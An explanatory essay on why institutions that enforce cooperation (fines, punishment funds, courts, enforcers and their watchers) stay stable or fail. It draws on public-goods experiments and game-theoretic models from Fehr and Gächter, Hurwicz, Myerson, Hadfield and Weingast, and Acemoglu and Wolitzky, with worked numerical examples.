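# What keeps reputation systems, enforcement bodies and coordination platforms stable

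## Why institutions that support cooperation need support themselves

Institutions are lasting sets of rules, applied by people or machines, that change the incentives for different kinds of behaviour. A small-claims court makes it expensive to break a contract. A rating site makes honest trading profitable, because buyers can look up how a seller treated earlier customers. An online marketplace gives strangers common rules for dealing with one another. All three let people cooperate who would otherwise have good reason to cheat, and all three cost something to run. They can also fail if members stop paying, officials take bribes, or customers move to a competitor with laxer rules. Researchers understand fairly well why people cooperate under a working institution, but they agree less on what keeps the institution working.

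### Four players and a shared fund

Economists study the underlying problem with the public goods game, in which each player gains by keeping their money, though all gain more if everyone contributes to a shared fund. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran it with groups of four. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides, at the same moment as the others, how many to put into the fund. Every token in the fund then pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens to a fund that reaches *G* in total therefore earns

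20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the other three do. The group as a whole receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from that token, a gain of 0.6. In a group of four, individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever each contributed token returns between 0.25 and 1 to each player.

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total before any fine | Each free rider earns after a fine of 25 |
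|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 | 19 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 | −5 |

A free rider takes the benefit without contributing. A contributor who becomes a free rider gains 12 tokens, however many of the others contribute (for example, going from 32 to 44 or from 24 to 36). If all four members free ride, each ends with 20 tokens instead of 32.

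Now suppose that anyone who contributes nothing loses 25 tokens. The free rider among three contributors ends up with 19 tokens instead of 44, while each contributor still has 24. In every mixed group, the contributors earn more than the free riders. If the threat of the fine leads everybody to contribute, nobody pays it.

A fine above 12 tokens makes contributing the better choice for a player who calculates. The fine must exceed 20 tokens to leave the free rider with less than the contributors, which matters if players copy whoever did best in their own group. Price, Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device*, make a similar distinction between two possible functions of punishment, recruiting reluctant people and removing the advantage that free riders have over participants. They argue that a disposition to participate could not have evolved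 unless something removed that advantage. From their data on who wants to punish, they concluded that the human desire to punish evolved to remove it and not to recruit people.

An institution that shifts payoffs this far makes a value competitive. Without the fine, people who care about doing their share earn less than those who don't, and the value becomes less common if others imitate success. Nick Bostrom (2004) argues more generally in *The Future of Human Evolution* that no type of person is fit or unfit in the abstract, because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes partly determine which types prosper.

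### The fine as a second public good

The last column of the table leaves out whoever collects the 25-token fine. Suppose the four players hire a watchman to do it for 8 tokens a round. The wage is easily worth paying, because full cooperation brings the group 128 tokens instead of 80, and each player still ends with 30 after paying 2. But a player who withholds their 2 tokens ends with 32 if the other three make up the difference. If all four reason this way and withhold their tokens, the watchman leaves, no one collects the fine, and each player is back at 20.

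The watchman must also be honest. A free rider who would have 19 tokens after the fine can offer the watchman 10 to look away. The free rider then keeps 34 tokens, more than the 32 that contributing would have brought, and the watchman gets 10 on top of the wage. The bribe makes free riding profitable again, even though the rule has not changed.

Players can also do the punishing themselves, but the cost then falls on them. In half of their experimental conditions, Fehr and Gächter let players see what the others had contributed and then assign points to them. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. In the round with one free rider, if two of the three contributors assign three points each, the free rider drops from 44 tokens to 17.6. The two punishers end up with 20 each, and the contributor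 who didn't punish has the most, with 24.

That third contributor is a second-order free rider, someone who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing non-cooperators to others. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010) call such people "second-order exploiters" in *Social Control and the Social Contract*. The punishers may recover their 4 tokens if the non-contributor starts contributing and the same four people meet again, since everyone then earns 32. The contributor who didn't pay to punish also earns 32. Punishment is thus itself a public good, as Price and colleagues observe, and the same problem arises with punishing those who don't punish, and so on.

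Purely selfish players would never pay to punish strangers, and so would never contribute either. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people did both. Some groups were reshuffled every round, so that a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same person again, and players still paid to punish. The further someone fell short of the group's standard, the more punishment points they received. Without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round, while groups that could punish kept average contributions at 50 to 95 percent of the endowment. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. So some people will enforce cooperation out of anger, without being paid to, at least for ten rounds and at laboratory stakes. The result is less informative about courts or rating sites, which have to keep paying staff long after that anger has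 faded.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people also hold punishers to account. Among the Turkana of Kenya, informal punishment by peers sustains participation in warfare with neighbouring groups. Mathew (2017) presented hypothetical cases to Turkana subjects and found that they wanted people punished both for leaving sanctioning to others and for sanctioning irresponsibly.

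### Selection at two levels

Behaviours spread when people copy what succeeds, or when those who practise them leave more descendants. Theorists often write this as the replicator equation. If a share *x* of the population follows some strategy, that share changes at the rate

*x* × (the strategy's payoff − the average payoff)

so strategies that earn more than average grow and the others shrink. An institution enters the equation by changing the payoffs. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, write *θ* for the amount that the institution adds to a strategy's payoff, positive for a reward and negative for a fine. In the four-player example, *θ* for free riders is −25.

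First-order selection is the spread or decline of behaviours and values among agents, according to what they pay under the current institutions. It takes *θ* as given. Second-order selection is the spread, change or disappearance of the institutions that set those payoffs, and so it concerns where *θ* comes from and whether it lasts. (Biologists use "second-order selection" for something else, selection on gene variants that alter such things as the mutation rate, as Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, explain.)

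Modellers can study how an institution affects cooperation by assuming that the institution itself is stable. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume an institution that "always acts and cannot be outcompeted". It pays for each reward or fine out of a budget that never runs out, though they subtract that cost when they measure welfare. The simplification lets them ask which behaviour an institution should reward. In their model, subsidising plain cooperators did little. Rewarding people who reward or punish their peers raised both cooperation and welfare, and fining those people lowered both. The same powers can therefore help or harm cooperation depending on whom the institution rewards or fines, which makes it awkward to assume that nobody will ever corrupt that choice.

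*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of second-order selection from an experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, which repeated a smaller German study from 2006. Participants played in groups of 12 for 30 rounds, and each round they chose between two versions of the public goods game. One version had no rewards or punishments, while the other let members spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. By the last round, between 64 percent of players (in Oxford) and 97 percent (in Zurich) had chosen the version with sanctions. Average contributions there ranged from 11 to 20 tokens out of 20 across the laboratories, compared with 1 to 3 in the version without sanctions. Average earnings were higher with sanctions in all seven places, though the differences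 in Oxford and Warsaw were small enough that they could be due to chance.

People will move to an institution that rewards cooperation, and its rival can lose all its members. But the experiment's software enforced both sets of rules at no charge to the players, and nobody could bribe it or let it deteriorate. Outside the laboratory, second-order selection favours whatever keeps an institution supplied with members, money or force, which may or may not be its benefit to cooperators.

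### How an institution fails

It helps to keep five kinds of failure apart, because a cure for one can make another worse.

- Lack of funds: the residents of an apartment block stop paying for the night porter, and parcels start to vanish from the lobby.
- Bribery: a restaurant inspector takes an envelope and passes a filthy kitchen. The hygiene rules are as good as ever, but a single decision was for sale.
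- Capture, when an institution comes to serve those it should restrain, or another narrow group: taxi owners fill the seats on the town's taxi board, and the board stops issuing new licences. Nobody need have broken a law.
- Decay, a gradual loss of accuracy, funding or willingness to enforce, without any takeover: a library waives a few late fees, then stops sending reminders, and after some years no longer knows which books it has.
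- Replacement by a rival: stallholders leave a market with strict checks on its scales for a cheaper one across the river. The inspectors they leave behind are still honest and have nobody to inspect.

More money fixes a funding shortage, but it also gives people more reason to try to capture the office that controls it. Letting members leave protects them from a captured board, but it also lets cheats escape enforcement by an honest board.

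People who cooperate but don't help pay for enforcement can threaten an institution more than open cheats do. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) simulated players on a grid, some of whom paid in advance into a fund for punishing the rest. Under favourable conditions, the fund stayed solvent even when half the players were defectors. It could not stay solvent while even a small fraction of players contributed to the public good but skipped the payment for enforcement.

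Successful cooperation can itself cause enforcement to decay. Sigmund and colleagues point out that when everyone cooperates, individuals who would punish a cheat earn exactly as much as those who wouldn't, because there is no one to punish. Selection then favors neither type, so the number of willing punishers can fall by chance until nobody is left to stop defectors when they return.

### Stability and the central enforcer

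Institutions that support cooperation each depend on people who could gain by not paying for them or by abusing them. This raises the questions of what keeps these institutions stable and whether stability requires one central enforcer above all the others.

Writers on the long-term future of AI worry that competition among very many AI systems might erode leisure, concern for the weak and other things that people value, unless institutions reward the agents that hold to them. Carlsmith (2025) sets out this worry at length in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, is more hopeful and expects competition itself to produce cooperation and the punishment of defectors, provided that power stays roughly equal and agents remember how others behaved.

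The best-known argument for a central enforcer is Bostrom's. Suppose a country taxes its most ruthlessly efficient inhabitants to protect ways of life it thinks worthwhile. This reduces its output, and a neighbour without such a policy outgrows it. The policy shields those ways of life from competition within the country, but selection then acts against the country itself. Only a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, avoids this problem, because it has no outside competitors. A singleton could be a world government, but he also counts a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code so widely held that it includes its own enforcement.

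The drawback of a singleton is that no rival can take over if it fails. Bostrom notes in *What is a Singleton?* that other states can now overtake one that stagnates or ruins its own economy, whereas if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation does. Having no rivals also prevents only one of the five failures, replacement by a rival. A singleton can still run short of funds, and its officials can still take bribes. A faction can capture it, or it can decay, and by then its members have nowhere else to go.

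## Who watches the enforcers, and how the chain of watchers can end

The four players could hire an inspector to check on the watchman who takes 10 tokens to overlook a free rider, but a free rider could bribe the inspector too, and then someone would have to check on the inspector. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on designing rules for self-interested people, addressed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought guardians do need oversight and that it sometimes works.

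### The legal game and the true game

A law lists the moves people may make and the consequences of each. Hurwicz calls these rules, together with people's preferences about the outcomes, the legal game. But people can also hide income, forge receipts or bribe the watchman. The true game includes every physically possible move, legal or not, and its actual consequences.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Hurwicz disagreed with economists who concluded from this that such an equilibrium enforces itself. He argued that they considered only legal moves and assumed that somebody checks the facts, collects the money and delivers the outcomes that the rules prescribe.

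In the four players' shared fund, full contribution is a Nash equilibrium of the legal game when the fine is in place. In the true game, players can also bribe the watchman, which pays better than contributing, so full contribution is not an equilibrium.

In Hurwicz's strictest definition, enforcement succeeds when every illegal move leaves a player worse off than some legal one, whatever the other players do. He considered this too demanding, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying once everyone else has stopped. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental Theory of Institutions*, suggested a weaker condition. Suppose all the other players keep to legal moves. Then for every illegal move *d* open to a player there must be some legal move *c* such that

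payoff from *c* > payoff from *d*

An arrangement that meets this condition is self-enforcing, meaning that everyone, including the enforcers, has reason to uphold it given what the others do. In Myerson's example, either player in a chess game could grab the opponent's king, but they would lose their reputation away from the board.

Many sets of rules can meet the condition in the same society. As Myerson points out, anyone can write a new constitution. It has no effect because people expect one another to follow the old one and to punish those who don't. The condition also covers only a player who breaks the rules alone, but watchers may break them together.

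### Hurwicz's ways out

If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", as Hurwicz put it. One guard can watch several others, but each guard's time is limited too. Yet people follow many rules most of the time, and Hurwicz offered several explanations for this.

Physical devices can replace some guards. Spikes at the exit of a parking lot slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way and, unlike a guard, can't be bribed. But the people who install the spikes and hold the key still have to be trusted. Hurwicz thought such devices were perhaps the least important of his explanations.

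Hurwicz used the term "intervenors" for people who are honest by disposition and have the power or standing to restrain the guardians below them. He thought that such people were rare, that some judges qualified, and that well-functioning societies try to put them in office. A chain of guardians can end with an intervenor, but those who appoint one must recognise honesty before they have seen it tested.

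Voters can watch the enforcers without being especially virtuous. Suppose the police and their supervisors are both corrupt. If the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them from office, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the police honest. The police in turn guard the voters, so the chain of watchers forms a loop. However, voters have to find out what the supervisors did, and finding out is a public good. A single vote rarely decides an election, so each voter can leave the checking to others.

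Ambition can also stop corruption from spreading upward. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed on a share to their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials, who weren't elected, set up a sting and had the corrupt staff arrested, which helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame. But ambition has limits as a safeguard. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2022), in *Monitoring with career concerns*, model a monitor who must keep spending effort to stay competent. The person being monitored may misbehave on purpose, because unpunished misbehaviour exposes the monitor as ineffective and discourages further effort. In the model, long-serving monitors take bribes to hide evidence.

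Another way to avoid an endless chain of watchers is to write one rule that applies at every level. In *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, Dixit (2009) imagined a business association whose members refuse to deal with anyone who wins a contract through bribery. The briber will offer some members a share of the profits to break the ban. The rule therefore treats anyone who deals with a cheater as a cheater too, so it also covers anyone who deals with that person. Dixit admitted this might be too optimistic, and he knew of no place that had tried it against corruption.

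### Three guards and a treasure

Hurwicz's last arrangement is a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three people are enough for everyone to have a watcher. Hurwicz said the circle works if being watched makes the guards behave honestly.

Suppose each guard earns 1 per period for as long as they stay honest. Their discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a payment due next period is worth 0.9 today, one due in two periods 0.81, and so on. Honest service is then worth

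1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

to each guard. A guard caught stealing loses all of it.

If guard 1 steals alone, guard 2 reports it. If guards 1 and 2 steal together, guard 3 reports guard 2. Any one honest guard can expose the theft. But if all three collude, nobody is left to report them before they split the treasure *T* and leave. Each gets *T*/3 and gives up 10, so collusion pays and the circle fails once *T* is above 30, however well each guard watches the next. An uneven split doesn't help the thieves, because each needs at least 10 to join in.

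With *n* guards, pay *w* and discount factor *δ*, the circle holds while

*T* ≤ *n* × *w* / (1 − *δ*)

| Guards | Pay per guard, each period | Discount factor | Total pay each period | Largest treasure they will protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 15 |

Doubling the number of guards costs the same as doubling their pay and protects the treasure equally well. The future pay the guards would together lose by stealing must be worth at least as much as the treasure. At a discount factor of 0.9, their pay must total at least a tenth of the treasure's value each period, or 30 for a treasure worth 300. Unlike raising pay, hiring more guards also makes it harder for them to agree on a theft in secret, which this calculation doesn't include.

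An institution becomes easier to rob when people expect it to fail, because the guards' honesty depends on their expectations as much as on their pay. If the guards learn that the treasury will close at the end of this period, each has only 1 left to lose, and together they will steal anything above 3.

### Leaders who owe their officials

Myerson extended Hurwicz's argument to the top of a government. He began with a rule from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. To stay honest, an official must expect rewards, forfeited on discovery, worth at least

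gain from abusing the office / chance of discovery

An official who could pocket 50, with one chance in five of discovery, needs to have 250 at stake. High offices combine large temptations with poor detection, so Myerson expects the people who hold them to be a very well-rewarded elite. (A later section uses similar arithmetic for the size of bribe an official will refuse.)

People would pay to get such a job. The state could therefore recover the cost by charging new officials a bond and returning it if they retire with a clean record. But this tempts the ruler to convict an honest official on a false charge, keep the bond and sell the post to someone else, since there is no higher court to which the official can appeal.

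Myerson studied the problem with a model of a ruler and a provincial governor. The ruler cannot see whether the governor is corrupt, but does see crises in the province. Crises occur at an average rate of *α* a year under an honest governor and at a higher rate, *β*, under a corrupt one. Corruption brings the governor *γ* a year. The ruler owes the governor a stock of future rewards, which Myerson calls the governor's credit, and each crisis normally reduces it by

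*τ* = *γ* / (*β* − *α*)

At this penalty, a corrupt governor loses as much from the extra crises as corruption brings in. Suppose corruption raises the rate of crises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year and earns the governor 2 a year. The penalty for each crisis must then be 5, which is the gain of 2 divided by the 0.4 extra crises a year.

The governor could also rebel. If rebellion is worth 20, the governor's credit must always be at least 25, so that a penalty of 5 doesn't make rebellion attractive. If a governor with a credit of 27 has a crisis in the province, the penalty would reduce the credit to 22, which is too low to absorb another penalty. In Myerson's solution, the ruler calls the governor to court for a trial with a partly random outcome. The governor has an 88 percent chance of returning to office with a credit of 25 and a 12 percent chance of being dismissed with nothing, for an average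 of 22.

The ruler would always prefer to dismiss a governor, because dismissal cancels what he owes the governor and lets him sell the office again. Governors who expect this can't trust his promises, so they will steal or rebel. Myerson's solution is a council of high officials who see how the ruler treats each of them. If he cheats one official, he loses the trust of all the others, and he cannot hold power without them. The ruler and the officials thus watch each other. Myerson calls what supporters collectively expect of their leader "an informal personal constitution".

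The council has to be small enough to hear a case against any member. Myerson thinks this is why family ties, old schools and personal loyalty so often hold ruling groups together. But the trust that lets members rely on one another would also help them share out the treasure, as the three guards might. The council protects officials from their ruler but does much less for people outside it. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, Myerson (2024) argues that a stable and prosperous state must also earn the trust of local elites, because people invest only where they are confident of its protection.

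### When private people do the punishing

Enforcers find it harder to collude against the public if they need the public's help. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, built a theory of law on this dependence. In their account, a central body decides which conduct is wrongful, and private people do much or all of the punishing.

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, set out a model with two buyers and one seller, who trade repeatedly. The seller can save money by delivering something worse than promised, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period. Suppose the price is 10, honest delivery costs the seller 6, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves 6. A lost sale next period costs the seller 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 3.6, so a boycott by one buyer doesn't deter cheating. A boycott by both costs 7.2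 and does. In general, with price *P* and delivery cost *c*, only a joint boycott works when

*δP* / (1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP* / (1 + 2*δ*)

The buyers therefore need each other, but they disagree about what counts as cheating. One may regard a late delivery as a breach of contract while the other doesn't mind. Each buyer's view is private, and neither will give up a profitable purchase unless they expect the other to do the same. A court, a guild or a council of elders can solve this by announcing which acts are wrongful, as long as both buyers know that they both follow its announcements.

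In the model, such a body cannot use force, so it has influence only while both buyers are willing to boycott the seller when it rules that the seller has done wrong. A buyer will do so if the rulings match the buyer's own view of wrongdoing often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile. If the rulings consistently favour one buyer, the other stops taking part and the seller can cheat them both. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) derives several familiar features of law from this need for support. Rules have to be public, clear and stable so that each buyer can predict what the other will do. Reasoning has to be impersonal, and procedures open, so that each buyer can expect future rulings to protect them as well.

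The buyers also discipline each other. A buyer who boycotts on behalf of the other shows that the arrangement is still worth keeping. If one fails to boycott, the other infers that joint punishment is over, and the seller is free to cheat. So each buyer has a reason to punish the seller even when the other was the victim.

Hadfield and Weingast cite ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush as places with legal order but no central police force. In a 2016 paper summarised by Econlib, they argue that a government cannot sustain the rule of law unless private people do a substantial part of the enforcing. *Normative Modules (2024)* applies their idea of a classifying institution to AI agents built on language models.

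Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge that the classifier has to satisfy only the people whose participation makes punishment effective. A group too poor or too small for its boycott to matter gets no protection from this mechanism. The 2011 model also doesn't explain where the classifier comes from or how people choose between rival ones.

### When to leave punishment to specialists

Most modern societies use specialised enforcers rather than boycotts to deal with burglars. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask when a group does better with such enforcers, given that they also need a reason to do their job. In the simplest version of their model, each of *k* producers decides how much effort to put into work that benefits everyone else, including the enforcer. The enforcer produces nothing but can spend effort to harm a producer who shirks. Everyone sees what everyone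 else does.

If enforcers are effective enough, cooperation is highest when the enforcer punishes a shirker once, as harshly as the enforcer is willing to. The other producers don't punish the shirker, and everyone cooperates again in the next period. But if the enforcer lets a shirker off, all producers stop cooperating permanently, and the enforcer loses everything their work would have brought.

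Let *x* be each producer's effort, *f*(*x*) the benefit of that effort to each other member, *y* the effort that the enforcer spends on a punishment, and *g*(*y*) the harm it does. The highest levels that the group can sustain satisfy

*x* = *g*(*y*)

*y* = *δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *k* × *f*(*x*)

A shirker saves *x*, so the punishment has to do at least that much harm. The enforcer will spend on punishment up to the value of all future cooperation by the *k* producers.

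If the other producers withhold cooperation while the enforcer also punishes the shirker, they can weaken the deterrent, because withholding cooperation reduces the enforcer's reward for punishing. Suppose future cooperation is worth 90 to the enforcer, and each unit the enforcer spends on punishment does 2 units of harm. The enforcer will spend up to 90, so the shirker can lose 180. If the producers also withhold cooperation for one period, the shirker and the enforcer each lose 10, because both benefit from the same work. The enforcer then has only 80 to gain by punishing and will spend no more than that, so the most the shirker can lose falls to 160 + 10 = 170.

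The answer changes if enforcement is inefficient. If each unit the enforcer spends does only half a unit of harm, the enforcer alone can inflict 45, while both sanctions together inflict 40 + 10 = 50. The dividing line is one unit of harm per unit spent. Below it, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the best arrangement adds some community punishment. The shirker may have to work harder than everyone else for a time, or the others may ostracise the shirker if they can exclude one person from the benefits of cooperation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that appointing an enforcer is more likely to raise cooperation when the group is large, when its members are patient, or when punishment is effective.

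Specialist enforcers also make cooperation less fragile. Suppose each person makes a mistake one time in a hundred. When the community punishes by withdrawing cooperation, a single producer's mistake can start a general collapse. With an enforcer, a collapse requires a producer to make a mistake and the enforcer to make another in response, which happens about one time in ten thousand for any one pair.

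The model extends to a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the one below. Only the top level answers to the public, and cooperation collapses only if every level fails in turn. The chain of watchers therefore ends with the public rather than with professional guards, as in Hurwicz's example of elections. The threat of collapse can also stop enforcers from robbing citizens, if robbery is as easy to see as a failure to punish.

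It is less clear that the public would carry out the threat. A permanent collapse hurts everyone, so people have good reason to forgive an enforcer's lapse and start again, and an enforcer who expects this has less to fear. Other economists have raised this objection to strategies based on spreading breakdown, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention. Their result identifies the best arrangement among those that could be stable in theory, and real police forces may not resemble it.

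Hadfield and Weingast want private people to help punish ordinary offenders, because relying on their help keeps the law fair. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the public should leave ordinary offenders to effective enforcers and punish only the enforcers. Much of the disagreement comes from their focus on different problems. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that everyone agrees on what shirking is, and look for the strongest incentives. Hadfield and Weingast see agreeing on what counts as wrongdoing as the main problem, which the need for willing punishers helps to solve.

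### Knowledge, agreement and collusion

In each of these arrangements, somebody has to learn when an enforcer misbehaves. Voters can't dismiss an official for a bribe they never hear about, and Myerson's council must see the ruler's trials. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that partial knowledge can be enough. Their arrangement can still work when producers see only their own dealings and what their current partners did in earlier ones. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that holds monitors responsible for monitoring even when it takes effort and nobody else sees what they observe.

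Someone who learns of a violation must also dare to report it. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study a monitor whom a corrupt official can punish for reporting. If the authorities act on every report, the official can tell from their response that the monitor reported him, which makes the threat of retaliation more effective.

People must then agree that what they saw was a violation. If half the public thinks the watchman let a cheat go and the other half thinks the accused was innocent, they won't withdraw their cooperation together. Citizens who want to act against a ruler face the same difficulty. Each person must also expect the others to act. Otto (2026) observes in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* that a sanction works only if people find it credible, and they find it credible only if they expect it to work.

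Finally, the people who could expose or punish a violation must not all find it profitable to join in. In the example, three guards can be bought for anything above 30. Thousands of voters or customers are much harder to buy, but a corrupt ruler doesn't need to buy them all. Dixit describes how a ruler facing a merchants' boycott can offer a few merchants special deals, each of which weakens the boycott. The merchants can hold together if they also boycott anyone who accepts such a deal, but they again need to find out who did.

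## Who pays for enforcement

Merchants lose trade when they boycott someone, and watchmen have to be paid. A group can cover such costs in two ways. In peer punishment, individuals who have seen someone cheat penalise the cheat directly, at their own expense. In pool punishment, members pay in advance into a fund that pays for punishment, as taxpayers do for a police force. The fund costs the same whether or not anyone cheats, whereas peer punishment costs nothing while everyone behaves.

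### Five strategies and the order in which they spread

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared the two methods in a model where people copy whoever earns more. In their main example, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Anyone who takes part can contribute 1 unit, which is tripled and divided among the other participants. If everybody contributes, each person earns 2. People can also stay out of the game and earn 1 for certain. They follow one of five strategies:

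- Contributors pay their unit and never punish.
- Defectors take part but pay nothing.
- Non-participants stay out.
- Peer punishers contribute, then spend 0.7 on each defector in their group to fine that defector 0.7.
- Pool punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 into a fund beforehand. The fund fines each defector 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group.

Without punishers, the first three strategies replace one another in a cycle. A defector among contributors earns 3 while they earn about 2, so defection spreads until nobody contributes and everyone earns 0. Staying out earns 1, so people then leave the game. A lone contributor among non-participants has nobody to play with and also earns 1. But if a second contributor appears by chance, the two earn 2 each whenever they meet, so contributing spreads again and defectors soon follow.

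Pool punishers can also spread among non-participants, because they earn 1.3 after paying into the fund. But once they have taken over, a contributor who doesn't pay into the fund earns 2, so contributors replace the pool punishers, and defectors then replace the contributors. In the long run, pool punishers make up the population only a seventh of the time.

The fund does far better if it also fines contributors who haven't paid into it. Punishing people who don't support enforcement is called second-order punishment. A contributor among four pool punishers saves 0.7 by not paying into the fund but loses 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 in fines. A defector saves 1.7 and loses the same 2.8, so neither type can spread and displace the pool punishers.

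Peer punishers last a long time even without second-order punishment. When everyone contributes, they have nobody to punish and earn 2, the same as plain contributors. A single plain contributor in a population of 100 punishers can therefore take over only by luck, with a 1 in 100 chance.

| Punishers in the population | Does the fund fine non-payers? | Share of time each kind of punisher prevails |
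|---|---|---|
| Pool only | No | 14% |
| Pool only | Yes | 100% |
| Peer only | – | 94% |
| Both | No | Peer 95%, pool 0.3% |
| Both | Yes | Pool 100% |

These figures assume that people always copy higher earners and very rarely try a strategy at random. In simulations with more experimenting, cooperation under peer punishment broke down when people picked a random strategy about one time in a hundred. A fund that fined non-payers survived much higher rates of random choice. But if nobody can stay out of the game, defectors take over in all these cases, because a population of defectors then cannot return to cooperation.

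### What a payment record reveals

Peer punishers could also fine plain contributors, but only if they could identify them. Plain contributors reveal themselves only when they leave a defector unpunished, which can't happen while everyone contributes. The number of willing punishers can therefore fall by chance, as described earlier, without anyone noticing. In the model, second-order punishment by peers made no difference to the long-run result.

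A fund's accounts show who has paid. If one of the four players in the earlier example withholds 2 tokens from the watchman's wage, the shortfall appears that same round, even if nobody has cheated for years. The fund can act immediately, before the shortfall has let any defectors in.

Everyone earns 1.3 under a stable fund, 35 percent less than the 2 they earn under peer punishment with full cooperation. Sigmund and colleagues summarise the result as "efficiency is traded for stability". The fund is stable only if it fines non-payers; otherwise it collapses even though its members pay the fee.

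### The Mutual Aid experiment

*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested the model of Sigmund and colleagues in a laboratory with 238 first-year students in Vienna. The students played in 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Each round they received 3 units, worth 10 cents each, and chose among four options: a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a punishment fund, or staying out for an extra 0.5 units.

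In all three games, a contribution of 1 unit became 3 units for the other players. In the peer game, a contributor could pay 0.5 units per defector to fine each of them 1 unit. In the fund game, players could pay 0.5 units in advance, and each payment added 1 unit to every fine. The fund fined only defectors in nine of the groups, and in the other nine it also fined contributors who hadn't paid into it. After each round, players saw how many people had chosen each option and what they had earned.

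| | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on peer punishment | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Players choosing the fund, first round | 31% | 36% |
| Players choosing the fund, last round | 19% | 63% |
| Players choosing peer punishment, last round | 48% | 33% |
| Decisions to contribute, all rounds | 48.9% | 88.2% |

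The fund won only where it fined non-payers, as the model predicted. Without those fines, players who chose the fund game paid into the fund in 54 of 1,149 decisions.

Peer punishment lasted longer than predicted. It should have vanished where the fund fined non-payers, but a third of those groups settled on it. Few of their members did any punishing, and those who did earned about a unit less per round than contributors who left it to others. Even so, free riding in the peer game stayed at 16 percent. Average earnings were almost the same in the two games, 4.49 units with peer punishment and 4.46 with the fund. Free riding and fines evidently cost the peer game about as much as the fund's fee cost its members, so players who copied success had little reason to move. Zhang and colleagues also note that nobody could retaliate against a peer punisher or bribe the fund, which made both methods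 look better than they might elsewhere. (A later section covers what punishment does to welfare.)

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found stronger support for the fund. Eight groups of five could use both the fund, called "police", and peer punishment in the same round. Once the police also fined players who did not pay for them, a majority paid in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero. In separate groups that had only the fund, fining non-payers cut average earnings by about a third. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that players would have gained if they had all switched from the fund to peer punishment, but anyone who stopped paying alone would have been worse off.

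### Whom to fine first

A fund with little money may be unable to fine everyone who deserves it. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, found that it can be a mistake to start with people who don't contribute to the public good, even though the fund exists to deter them.

The experiment used the same four-player game as Fehr and Gächter, and gave each player another 9 tokens a round that could go to a fund for fines. When each token in the fund paid for a one-token fine, only one of four arrangements produced high contributions to the public good. That fund first fined people who had paid too little into it, then used what was left to fine low contributors. A fund that reversed the order usually ran short before it reached the non-payers, so people had little reason to pay. A fund that fined only non-payers collected plenty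 of money, but contributions to the public good stayed low.

In a second experiment, each token paid for three tokens' worth of fines. The order in which the fund fined the two groups then stopped mattering, because it could afford to fine both. The fund still had to fine non-payers to get high contributions.

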